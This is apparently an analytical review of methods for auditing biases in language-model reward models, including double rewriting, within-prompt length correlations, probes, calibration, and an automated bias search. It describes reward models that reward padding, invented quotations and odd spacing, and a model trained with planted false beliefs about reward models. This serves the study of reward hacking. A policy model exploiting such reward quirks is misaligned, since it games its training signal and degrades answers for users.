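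The proof also assumes that both rewrites preserve the content in $z$, but sometimes they don't. One response in HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with human quality ratings, summarized the treatment options for anxiety and scored 0.164. When asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make that more helpful, GPT-4o could not recover the lost summary and wrote a request for more details about pills, which scored 0.040. Double rewriting records this as a small negative effect of helpfulness.

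### Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true effect of length on a real reward model's scores, so Reber and colleagues built tests in which they could be fairly sure of the answer. In one, they took IMDB film reviews and added typos only to those that begin with a vowel. They scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an openly released reward model. The model should penalize typos, but its scores should not depend on whether a review begins with a vowel.

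As the rate of planted typos rose, the naive estimator showed a growing penalty for beginning with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimator did too, because GPT-4o corrected typos while changing the opening. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with one rewrite therefore gives an effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewriting estimate stayed close to zero at every typo rate.

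This also worked in another printed sample, where GPT-4o corrected only the opening sentence and left the rest of the review full of errors. Both rewrites contained the same remaining errors, so their ArmoRM scores differed by only 0.0002, while the original scored about 0.01 lower than either.

To study length, they used DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify text as positive or negative, as a stand-in for a reward model. Like a reward model, it gives text a numerical score, which the length of a review should hardly affect. They drew samples of about 9,000 IMDB reviews in which length and sentiment were more and more closely linked, from a first sample where half of the reviews of each sentiment were long to a last one where every positive review was long and every negative review was short.

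The naive estimate of the length effect rose steeply along this series, even though the classifier did not change. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, and only the single-rewrite estimate drifted slowly downwards as the link grew stronger.

A further test used ArmoRM and 5,148 HelpSteer responses, with samples in which the link between helpfulness and complexity grew progressively stronger. The true effect of helpfulness is unknown, but it should not depend on how the auditor samples the data. The naive estimate rose as the link grew stronger, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant and was steadier than the single-rewrite estimate.

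These tests are good evidence that the naive estimator can report effects that don't exist and that double rewriting mostly does not. They are weaker evidence that double rewriting gets the *size* of a real effect right. In the two tests with a known answer, the true effect was about zero. When a feature has no influence on the score, side effects of rewriting cannot interact with it, so the additivity assumption holds automatically. The HelpSteer test involved a real effect, but a method that always recovered half of it would also have given a constant line.

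### Length on public reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied both methods to three leading open reward models of 2024, FsfairX, ArmoRM and a model from NCSOFT, using IMDB, ELI5 and HelpSteer. They divided each effect by the spread of the scores to compare models with different units. The naive estimator gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment.

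Confounding can make an estimated effect too large or too small. If RATE's sentiment result is right, the positive responses in these datasets had other properties that lowered their scores, so the naive estimator underestimated the reward for being positive.

The most useful comparison is between FsfairX and the NCSOFT model, because the second is a corrected version of the first. To make the NCSOFT model, Park, Jwa and colleagues (*OffsetBias*, 2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write responses that looked impressive but contained errors or answered a slightly different question. They paired each with a plainer correct response, which gave 8,504 pairs, and trained a reward model on these pairs and some of FsfairX's original data. Then they merged its weights with those of FsfairX.

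The repair for length was tested on hand-made pairs in which the longer response is wrong. FsfairX scored the correct response higher in 41.2% of the pairs, and the repaired model did so in 82.4%. There are only 17 distinct pairs, so this apparently big improvement is 14 correct choices instead of 7.

On the labelled datasets, too, the naive estimator made the repaired model look much less biased towards length than FsfairX. RATE showed a smaller improvement. Reber and colleagues conclude that the repair achieved less than it first seemed to, and that it may have accidentally led the model to penalize complexity. Park and colleagues had themselves warned that a collection of counterexamples to a bias introduces the opposite bias.

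The doubled score on the hand-made pairs and the modest change under RATE can both be correct. In the hand-made pairs, the longer response is also the wrong one, so a model can improve by detecting errors better, even if it still favors length as much as before. The rewritten pairs are meant to have the same content, so there should be no difference in correctness to detect. The hand-made pairs are therefore better for testing whether length will outweigh correctness, and RATE is better for measuring how much length alone changes the reward.

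### How far the claim reaches

Reber and colleagues suggest from these results that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact of bias in naive evaluations". Their case against the naive auditing method is strong. An average difference between long and short responses in a labelled dataset is not evidence that a reward model rewards length, and the DistilBERT test shows how large the error can become. But the claim needs more caution when applied to reward models in general.

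Some of the gap between the two methods may come from failed rewrites. The anxiety summary shows how lost content can shrink an effect or reverse it. Rewrites that change nothing can also shrink the average effect. For one HelpSteer response about a Bible story, the original and both rewrites scored 0.15391, so the measured effect was zero. Both problems appeared in the helpfulness samples, where a rewriter has to invent or destroy information, and they are probably less severe for length. But shortening also removes content. In the small ELI5 table, the four long originals scored higher on average than the long versions GPT-4o rebuilt from its own summaries, even though GPT-4o had also polished the rebuilt versions.

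The measured effect of length also depends on how the rewriter lengthens an answer. One ELI5 response read "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?" GPT-4o lengthened it by changing the wording to "the last occasion on which you drew a comparison" and spelling out both abbreviations. The longer version scored slightly lower. These changes are padding, and a reward model that penalizes padding may still give a higher score for a third example or a worked step. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the instruction changes the attribute that the rewriter modifies. A small effect in their experiments therefore means that this kind of lengthening, in the amounts GPT-4o chose, raised scores little.

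The 2024 models are also no longer representative. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that, with correctness held fixed, an older reward model favored wordy answers while several newer ones penalized them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reused double rewriting on a later group of models, which preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Length effects can therefore persist after confounding is removed, and their direction depends on the model.

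Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature will carry over to a policy trained with that model. Answers may get longer even if padding earns no reward, as in the correctness example. Lamparth and colleagues note that longer responses are over-represented among the ones people chose, so real preference data could have the same effect.

Which measure of length bias is more useful depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N will favor longer responses if the better candidates also tend to be longer, and the naive difference among the candidates may predict this better than RATE does. In reinforcement learning, the policy can also learn to pad its answers as a separate strategy, and then the more useful number is the ATU measured on its own answers rather than on film reviews or Reddit posts.

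## Length measured across prompts and within one prompt

Early evidence for length bias was mostly a correlation between response length and score. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made the finding well known in *A Long Way to Go*. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) write in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* that reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores regardless of helpfulness. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, list Singhal's paper among several in which researchers replaced the reward model with a simple metric that rewards surface features, often with little loss in the trained policy's performance.

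Developers responded by subtracting length penalties from scores and by curating training data to remove the preference for longer responses. Auditors often check whether these fixes work by measuring the correlation between length and score again. But a correlation over a whole dataset compares responses to different prompts as well as responses to the same prompt, and the correlation can be positive in one comparison and negative in the other.

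### Four responses to two prompts

Suppose prompt A has two responses, of 100 and 200 tokens, which score 1.0 and 0.5. Prompt B has two responses, of 500 and 600 tokens, which score 3.0 and 2.5. Within each prompt, the longer response scores half a point less, but over all four responses, the correlation between length and score is +0.88, and a fitted line rises by 0.44 points per 100 tokens. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

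The pooled correlation gets its sign from a sum that splits into two parts. Write $\ell_{xi}$ and $r_{xi}$ for the length and score of response $i$ to prompt $x$, $\bar\ell_x$ and $\bar r_x$ for the averages within that prompt, and $k_x$ for its number of responses. Then

$$\sum_{x,i}(\ell_{xi}-\bar\ell)(r_{xi}-\bar r)=\sum_x k_x(\bar\ell_x-\bar\ell)(\bar r_x-\bar r)+\sum_{x,i}(\ell_{xi}-\bar\ell_x)(r_{xi}-\bar r_x).$$

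For the four responses, this is 750 = 800 − 50, where the 800 comes from the gap between the prompts and the −50 from the comparisons within them. A prompt offset changes $\bar r_x$, so it affects the first part but cancels in the second. We can therefore give the pooled correlation almost any value by lowering both scores under prompt B.

| Points taken off both B scores | B scores | Pooled correlation | Correlation within each prompt |
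| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 and 2.5 | +0.88 | −1 |
| 1.875 | 1.125 and 0.625 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.0 and −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The reward models in all three rows predict the same preferences, but an auditor who looked only at the pooled column would report a strong bias towards length in the first, no bias in the second and a strong bias towards brevity in the third.

The gap between prompts need not be all offset, since prompt B may simply have better answers.

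### Where the habit comes from

The two responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so a reward model learns about length from human choices only by comparing responses to the same prompt. Verhoeven and colleagues studied what it learns by training the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of PRISM, and again on 25 subsets of a larger dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets. For each pair, they compared the probability the model gave to the human choice with and without training on that pair. A large difference means the model had to memorize the pair.

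The models could usually predict people's choice without having seen the pair when people had chosen the longer or more complex response, but they often had to memorize the pair when people had chosen the shorter one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs typically had brief chosen responses, some of them a single word. So the models had learned a general rule that longer is better, and had memorized cases where the shorter response won as exceptions. During training, a policy's responses are new to the reward model, so the general rule applies to them and the memorized exceptions don't help.

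Verhoeven and colleagues used conditional Shapley values to measure the role of length. On PRISM, the average size of the attribution to the number of lemmas (dictionary forms of words) was 0.16 for unseen pairs and 0.07 for pairs in the training data. Because the Shapley values are conditional, the exact split between lemmas, tokens and sentences means little. They also warn that these are associations, and that the estimates are noisy because each pair has five held-out runs. Still, a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

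### Padding the correct answer

Some developers have tried to remove this rule through training. Fein and colleagues tested the results on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, where an answer can be much longer without being more or less correct. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect answer, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct answer at two to three times the length with the same final answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

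The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. If length has no influence, this rate should be the same for the concise and verbose versions. The models tested were an older one based on DeBERTa, released by OpenAssistant in 2023, and four recent ones, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The last column of the table gives each model's pooled correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers many kinds of prompts.

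| Reward model | Correct answer wins when concise | Correct answer wins when verbose | Change in points | Pooled correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.296 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.369 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.267 |

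DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer was padded. The four recent models favored the correct answer less often when it was padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, scored the wrong answer higher in 19% of cases when the correct answer was concise and in 44% when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated these models' training data to remove the preference for verbosity.

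The pooled correlations are nevertheless positive for all five models. An auditor who saw only Skywork-Llama-8B's pooled correlation of 0.267 would conclude that the model mildly favors length, and would miss that padding a correct answer makes that answer lose more often.

The effect in the four-response example explains only part of this result for Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues also had a small language model write 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts and calculated the correlation between length and score separately for each prompt. For Skywork-Llama-8B, these correlations averaged +0.134 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and +0.022 on GSM8K, so longer responses to the same prompt tended to score slightly higher. The penalty appeared only when a language model had padded a finished answer. A longer sampled response may cover more of what the user asked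 for, while padding adds words to a complete answer.

AllenAI-Llama-8B is closer to the invented example. Its pooled correlation is 0.369 on RewardBench 2, and its average within-prompt correlation is −0.061 on AlpacaEval, although the two figures come from different responses.

Llama rewrote the verbose answers but not the concise ones, so clumsy phrasing or new mistakes in the working may explain part of the drop. RATE uses a second rewrite to remove side effects like these.

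### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, $h$. They averaged $h$ over the verbose correct answers and over the concise correct answers, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$, called a linear probe. Each question contributes one answer to each average, so anything $h$ encodes about the question alone cancels out. The correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

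$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the score is a linear function of $h$, with weights $w$, it changes by

$$r' - r = -(w^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

The factor $w^\top p$ is positive when the model rewards this kind of length and negative when the model penalizes it. The same procedure therefore lowers the scores of long answers in the first case and raises them in the second.

It mostly worked on the maths answers. DeBERTa's preference for the padded correct answer fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. That is close to chance, as was its accuracy on concise answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B improved from 56.2% to 75.5% on verbose answers. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B, from 67.7% to 69.8%, was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

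A single direction may not capture everything a model encodes about length. In a related test, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell verbose from concise answers using $h$, removed the direction it relied on, and trained a second classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.509, while the score for the smallest Skywork model fell only from 1.000 to 0.770.

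After this correction, the pooled correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa. It rose for the four recent models, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, because the correction gave points back to long responses. The correction stopped many correct answers from losing because of their length under AllenAI-Llama-8B, so the rise in its pooled correlation doesn't mean the model became more biased.

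For best-of-N on AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built new probes from the two longest and two shortest of the 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. On 512 other prompts, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. A judge then compared the responses selected by the corrected and original reward models, with a statistical adjustment for length. The corrected version had a win rate between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of the five reward models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, even though that model's correlation had moved almost to zero.

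On GSM8K, where answers are right or wrong, the average within-prompt length correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct selections rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole average gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model moved by more than 0.2 points. This makes sense because DeBERTa was the only model with a sizeable length correlation within these questions (+0.297).

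The probe also removed a slightly different "length" feature depending on the choice of examples. With padded maths answers, the correction for Skywork-Llama-8B added points to longer responses. With sampled AlpacaEval responses, it weakened the model's preference for longer ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, criticize earlier edits as fixed and instead select corrections for each new dataset. But their selection relies partly on how strongly scores and features vary together over the whole dataset, so prompt offsets can influence it.

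### A calibration that passes the pooled test

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed a different repair in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. They assume that a score is the sum of an unbiased score and a term that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + c(\ell).$$

They estimate $c$ by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many responses plotted against length, then subtract this estimate from the scores. They fit the curve with local regression, which gives most weight to responses of similar length.

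For the four responses, a straight line fitted in place of the curve rises by 0.44 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting it brings the pooled correlation to zero. But within each prompt, the longer response scored 0.5 points lower than the shorter one before the subtraction, and it scores 0.94 points lower afterward. The calibration wrongly treats the score difference between the prompts as an effect of length and penalizes longer responses for it.

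Lamparth and colleagues found the same problem when they re-tested the calibration on the five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlations look very different.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, calibrated | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
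| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |

After calibration, all four recent models had a negative correlation with length on AlpacaEval, and for three of them it was larger than the original correlation. On GSM8K, all five models had a positive correlation, and those of the four recent models were larger than before. The calibration helped DeBERTa, which did favor longer responses within prompts.

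The opposite signs fit the arithmetic of the example. Subtracting a curve that rises with length lowers the within-prompt correlation, as on AlpacaEval, and subtracting one that falls raises it. The GSM8K curve probably fell with length, because harder problems take more steps and also produce more wrong answers, which score lower. If so, the calibration raised the scores of long answers to correct for an apparent length penalty that was really an effect of question difficulty.

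The selected responses got worse in some cases. Best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the calibrated AllenAI-Llama-8B. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate was significantly below 50% for two models and significantly above it for two others.

Lamparth and Fein worked on both the re-test and the competing probe, so results from another group are useful. Shinoda and colleagues, who also propose their own method, tested the calibration on two older reward models. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses, calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy at recognizing a good response with plain styling from 49.8% to 80.1%, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the good response had elaborate styling. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, as the calibration mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

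Their training experiments gave better results for calibration. They had each reward model pick the best and worst of five responses to the same prompt, then trained two language models on these pairs. Calibration raised the length-adjusted win rate in all four combinations of reward model and language model, although the unadjusted win rate fell in three of them. A pooled calibration can therefore help with choices within a prompt, probably when the reward model also favors longer responses there. The recent models in the re-test had little of this within-prompt preference, so subtracting a steep pooled curve overcorrected.

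### Choosing the measure by its use

The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N, which picks among responses to one prompt, and for reinforcement learning, where prompt offsets don't affect the optimal policy. Lamparth and colleagues advise against reporting only pooled measures for either use. To correct a bias, they recommend subtracting each prompt's average length and score before doing the linear fit. For the four responses, this gives a slope of −0.5 points per 100 tokens whatever the offsets are.

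Neither correlation shows what else a correction changes. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty also made the policy more confident.

Data filtering can require the pooled measure, because offsets affect which responses are kept when a developer takes the top scores across prompts. The four responses average 350 tokens. Keeping the better response to each prompt leaves those of 100 and 500 tokens, which lowers the average to 300. Keeping the two highest scores overall leaves both responses to prompt B, which raises the average to 550 and drops prompt A from the training data.

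A pooled calibration suits the second rule better. Once the developer subtracts the fitted line, the two highest scores belong to the 100-token response to A and the 500-token response to B, so the filtered data includes both prompts. But if long responses to B scored higher because they were better, the calibration would lead the developer to discard good data for being long. If the developer instead filters within each prompt, as Shinoda and colleagues did when they picked the best and worst of five, the offsets cancel and the within-prompt correlation is again the one to check.

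## Formatting judged by prompt type and by human preference

Comparing responses to the same prompt removes the prompt offset, but the auditor still has to average the results over some set of prompts. The choice of prompts matters if a reward model gives higher scores for a feature in answers to some requests but not others. Formatting is a likely case, since most readers want numbered steps in a guide to changing a tyre but not in a condolence letter. People often like lists, so the auditor also needs a standard for deciding when a reward model favours them too much.

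### Adding a list on two sets of prompts

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measures how formatting affects the scores of Skywork-V2-8B, an openly released reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 when the paper was written. Language models added one formatting feature at a time to existing responses, with instructions to leave the content, length, tone and other formatting unchanged. The responses were to 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 prompts that ask how to do an everyday task.

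| Feature added | Change in score, broad mixture | Change in score, how-to prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists | +0.02 (±0.14) | +2.30 (±0.28) |
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |

Bold text was the only one of the seven formatting features tested that raised scores on the broad mixture of prompts. On how-to prompts, lists raised scores too, by more than twice as much as bold text.

The broad result does not show that lists are irrelevant to most scores, because it is a weighted average. If a share $p_t$ of the prompts is of type $t$, and the feature changes the score by $R_t$ on that type, the overall effect is

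$$R = \sum_t p_t R_t.$$

If 10% of the prompts in a mixture are how-to requests, and lists raise the score on those by an average of 2.30, then an overall effect of 0.02 means that lists change the score by an average of −0.23 on the rest. Because a policy's response depends on the prompt, it can learn to add lists only where they raise the score, and someone looking only at the overall average would not expect this.

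### A bias as a disagreement with a judge

Users may want lists in how-to guides, so a reward model that prefers them there is not necessarily biased. To separate such preferences from biases, Wang and colleagues compare the reward model with an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a cheap substitute for human judgement. For a feature $A$, $R(A)$ is how much higher the reward model scores the version with the feature, averaged over rewritten pairs. The judge's win rate, $J(A)$, is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers that version, counting a tie as half. The feature is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$.

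This definition compares the direction of the two preferences and ignores their size. If the judge preferred lists in 55% of pairs and the reward model in 95%, lists would not count as a bias. A feature also doesn't count if the judge is indifferent to it. Ending an answer to a Python question with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points, but the judge's win rate was 0.50, so the phrase is not a bias by this definition, even though a policy could still learn to end every answer with it.

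Language models also write the pairs. Double rewriting is meant to cancel the side effects of rewriting, but for most features Wang and colleagues compared the original response with a single rewrite. As a safeguard, they repeated the rewriting with models from three companies: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. An effect that appears with several rewriters is less likely to come from the habits of one. These habits matter, since the score changes from any two rewriters correlated at only about 0.5 across individual responses. The check would not detect a habit that all three share, such as tidying up while editing.

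### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

The experiments on length began with a feature that auditors already suspected. To find new features, Wang and colleagues automated the search and ran it separately on 20 topics.

1. The auditors write a one-line description of a topic. One language model invents scenarios that fit it, and another writes user prompts for each scenario.
2. Six open language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
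3. A language model reads several answers to one prompt with their scores and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring answers. The scores it sees are reversed, so it looks for flaws in what it takes to be the worst answers. The instructions do not mention biases of reward models, because the language model might then list the famous ones.
4. A language model merges similar proposals, which leaves 64 features.
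5. GPT-5-mini adds each feature to answers for a small batch of prompts. The program drops features with the lowest effects on the score (at most 40% of them), then features the judge likes best (at most 30%).
6. From the rest, the program keeps 16, starting with those that no other feature beats on both measures. A language model writes four variations of each, and the program tests these in the next round. After five rounds, ten features remain.
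7. All three rewriters add the remaining features to answers for new prompts. The auditors keep features that pass a statistical test on both measures, then remove duplicates and anything people would not mind.

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues tested them on prompts not used in the search. They confirmed a candidate only if both the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike were statistically significant with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten candidates passed.

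| Feature added | Topic | Score change with GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku and Grok | Judge's win rate | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation from a named official, without a source | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | Yes |
| Three spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 0.11 to 0.55 | Yes |
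| Long bullets in place of punchy lines | TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 0.18 to 0.33 | No |
| "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 0.50 | No |

The long TikTok bullets had the largest effect of all 17 candidates, but only when GPT-5-mini wrote them. GPT-5-mini also did all the rewriting during the search, so a feature could survive because the reward model happened to score GPT-5-mini's version of it highly. Two other unconfirmed candidates show the same pattern. The final test ruled these candidates out, but an audit with only one rewriter would have reported them.

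The confirmed effects depend on the responses to which the rewriters added the feature, and many of these were short refusals. In the random sample of pairs that Wang and colleagues print, all three original answers on unethical behavior are refusals, and one reads "I can't help with this." Two of the three on conspiracy theories also begin by declining to help. On conspiracy prompts, adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing raised the score by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Part of that increase may come from adding anything at all to a one-line refusal. A developer whose policy writes full replies to such prompts would need to measure the effect again on those replies.

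### Triple spaces and invented details

The triple-space bias surprised Wang and colleagues most. The search that found it began with a typo in one of the sampled answers on politics, which led the language model to propose "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a feature. The reward model penalized such errors by 0.40 points and the next variation, doubled words, by 0.76. The variation after that, extra spacing between words, raised the score by 0.91, and triple spaces came next. The program could reach a rewarded feature through two penalized ones because it drops only part of the population in each round.

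They then added triple spaces to answers on all 20 topics, with 240 cases for each. These are six of the results:

| Topic | Change in score from triple spaces |
| --- | --- |
| Affirming a conspiracy theory | +2.37 (±0.24) |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 (±0.22) |
| Everyday how-to guides | +0.25 (±0.31) |
| Python debugging | −2.20 (±0.25) |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 (±0.37) |
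| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 (±0.43) |

The effect was clearly positive on 11 topics, clearly negative on 7 and close to zero on 2. The average across topics, weighted equally, is 0.07 points. An auditor who pooled these prompts would conclude that the reward model barely responds to triple spaces, although the effect on most topics is many times that size. Wang and colleagues observe that the preference appears mostly in conversational requests for plain text, but they have no complete explanation. Dream interpretation also fits that description, yet it is among the negative topics.

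The second case study concerns questions about plausible events that never happened. One prompt asked whether an update to the game Elden Ring had secretly enabled play between consoles and PCs. The original answer said that it could not verify this. The rewrite added an invented quotation from the game's developer, "No crossplay changes", and the reward model tends to prefer such quotations. Wang and colleagues suspected that the search had found a special case of a broader bias, so they wrote a more general feature by hand: specific, false details that are not obviously wrong. Adding these raised the score by 2.52 points (±0.51), while the judge's win rate was 0.156.

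### Features that the samples do not vary

An automated search can only start from features that its language model detects in the sampled answers. To find out when it misses a feature, Wang and colleagues planted biases in an ordinary reward model. They added a fixed bonus to the score of any response with a chosen feature, plus random noise to imitate everything else that affects a score. The chosen features were section headers, lists, and an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly". The researchers then checked whether the language model proposed the planted feature.

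It often did so even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. The share of sampled answers with the feature mattered much more. The language model rarely proposed a feature that nearly all or nearly none of the answers had, and did best when a good number had it and a good number did not. There were only ten attempts per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain, but simple probability predicts this shape. If each answer has the feature with probability $q$, a group of $k$ answers contains both kinds with probability

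$$1 - q^k - (1-q)^k.$$

The chance that a group of eight answers includes some with a feature and some without it is 99% when half of all answers have the feature, 34% when 5% or 95% have it, and 8% when 1% or 99% have it. In the other groups, the feature does not vary, so comparing the answers cannot reveal its effect.

Variations can lead the search to features that don't appear in the sampled answers. For example, the search found triple spaces, which none of the original answers on politics had. But it started from a single typo in those answers, and a different sample might not have contained one. Wang and colleagues also compared five rounds of variation with one large round that tested the same number of features. The five-round search looked better, but they ran each version only once.

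They conclude that the search probably did not miss any obvious and pervasive bias. This seems too optimistic for features that are pervasive in the answers. Lists add 2.30 points on how-to prompts, yet none of the 17 candidates came from the how-to topic. The judge may prefer lists there too, in which case they are not a bias under the definition. But if nearly every sampled guide already had a list, the language model would have had no reason to mention lists. The search can easily miss a feature that every policy already overuses, and that may be the feature a developer most needs to know about.

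The results of a quite different method also depend on the type of reference text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. These beliefs were planted and are not biases of a real reward model, but uncovering them resembles an audit. Kocher and colleagues fed the same reference text to this model and to the version from before the training, and listed the words whose predicted probability had risen most consistently. The list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favor recipes with chocolate. Spanish or multilingual reference text produced color words, which matched a belief about Spanish-language responses, and maths problems produced words related to a belief about writing probabilities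 as odds.

### People as the standard

Bharadwaj and colleagues replaced the LLM judge with people. They tested four reward models trained on the first Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The features they studied include structure (mostly lists), length, jargon, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbot answers, for the first three features, and 100 questions about language-processing research for vagueness. GPT-4o wrote the answers and produced the pairs by double rewriting.

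Three people then judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online workers judged structure, length and jargon. Three of the researchers judged vagueness, which required expert knowledge.

Let $m_i = 1$ if the reward model gives the higher score to the version of pair $i$ with more of the feature, and let $h_i = 1$ if the human majority prefers that version. Otherwise they are 0. The two measures are

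$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model favors the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the majority.

The reward models favored the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, their largest skew on any feature. Structure still had the lowest miscalibration of all the features, about 15%, because people favored the structured answers about as often. For jargon and vagueness, miscalibration was above 50%. The reward models were almost evenly split on jargon, preferring the version with more of it in 47.5% of pairs, while the human majority preferred that version in only 20.9%.

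It is tempting to read the 15% as evidence that the reward models know when people want a list. The arithmetic gives little support for this. If a model with skew $s$ and people with skew $h$ made their choices independently, they would disagree in a share

$$s(1-h) + h(1-s)$$

of pairs. With both at 0.895, that is 18.8%, not much more than the measured figure. A model that *always* preferred the structured answer would disagree with people in only 10.5% of pairs. Low miscalibration on structure mostly reflects the fact that both sides nearly always say yes. For jargon, independent choices would give 48.5%, so the reward models' preferences told Bharadwaj and colleagues almost nothing about which jargon-heavy answers people would accept. To find out whether a reward model recognizes the exceptions, an auditor needs more pairs in which people reject the formatted answer.

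The 89.5% also seems to contradict the near-zero effect of lists that Wang and colleagues found on their broad mixture, but the two studies used different reward models and made different comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers "more structured", which permits headings and bold text as well as lists, while Wang and colleagues held all formatting except lists fixed. The prompts differed too, and short factual questions may suit lists better than a broad mixture does. A count of wins can also be high even when the average change in score is small, if a few large losses offset many small gains.

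### Retraining against a feature that people like

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. Structure and jargon were both more common in the responses that people had chosen (65.5% and 54.4% respectively). The reward models seem to have turned modest tendencies into strong ones. On the rewritten pairs, length correlated at −0.09 with human choices and +0.67 with the reward models' choices.

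To correct this, they selected training pairs in which neither response had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The new pairs train the reward model to prefer the chosen response to a rejected one with the added feature, such as lists or jargon. They trained separate versions for each feature, with 500 to 1,000 new pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

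| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

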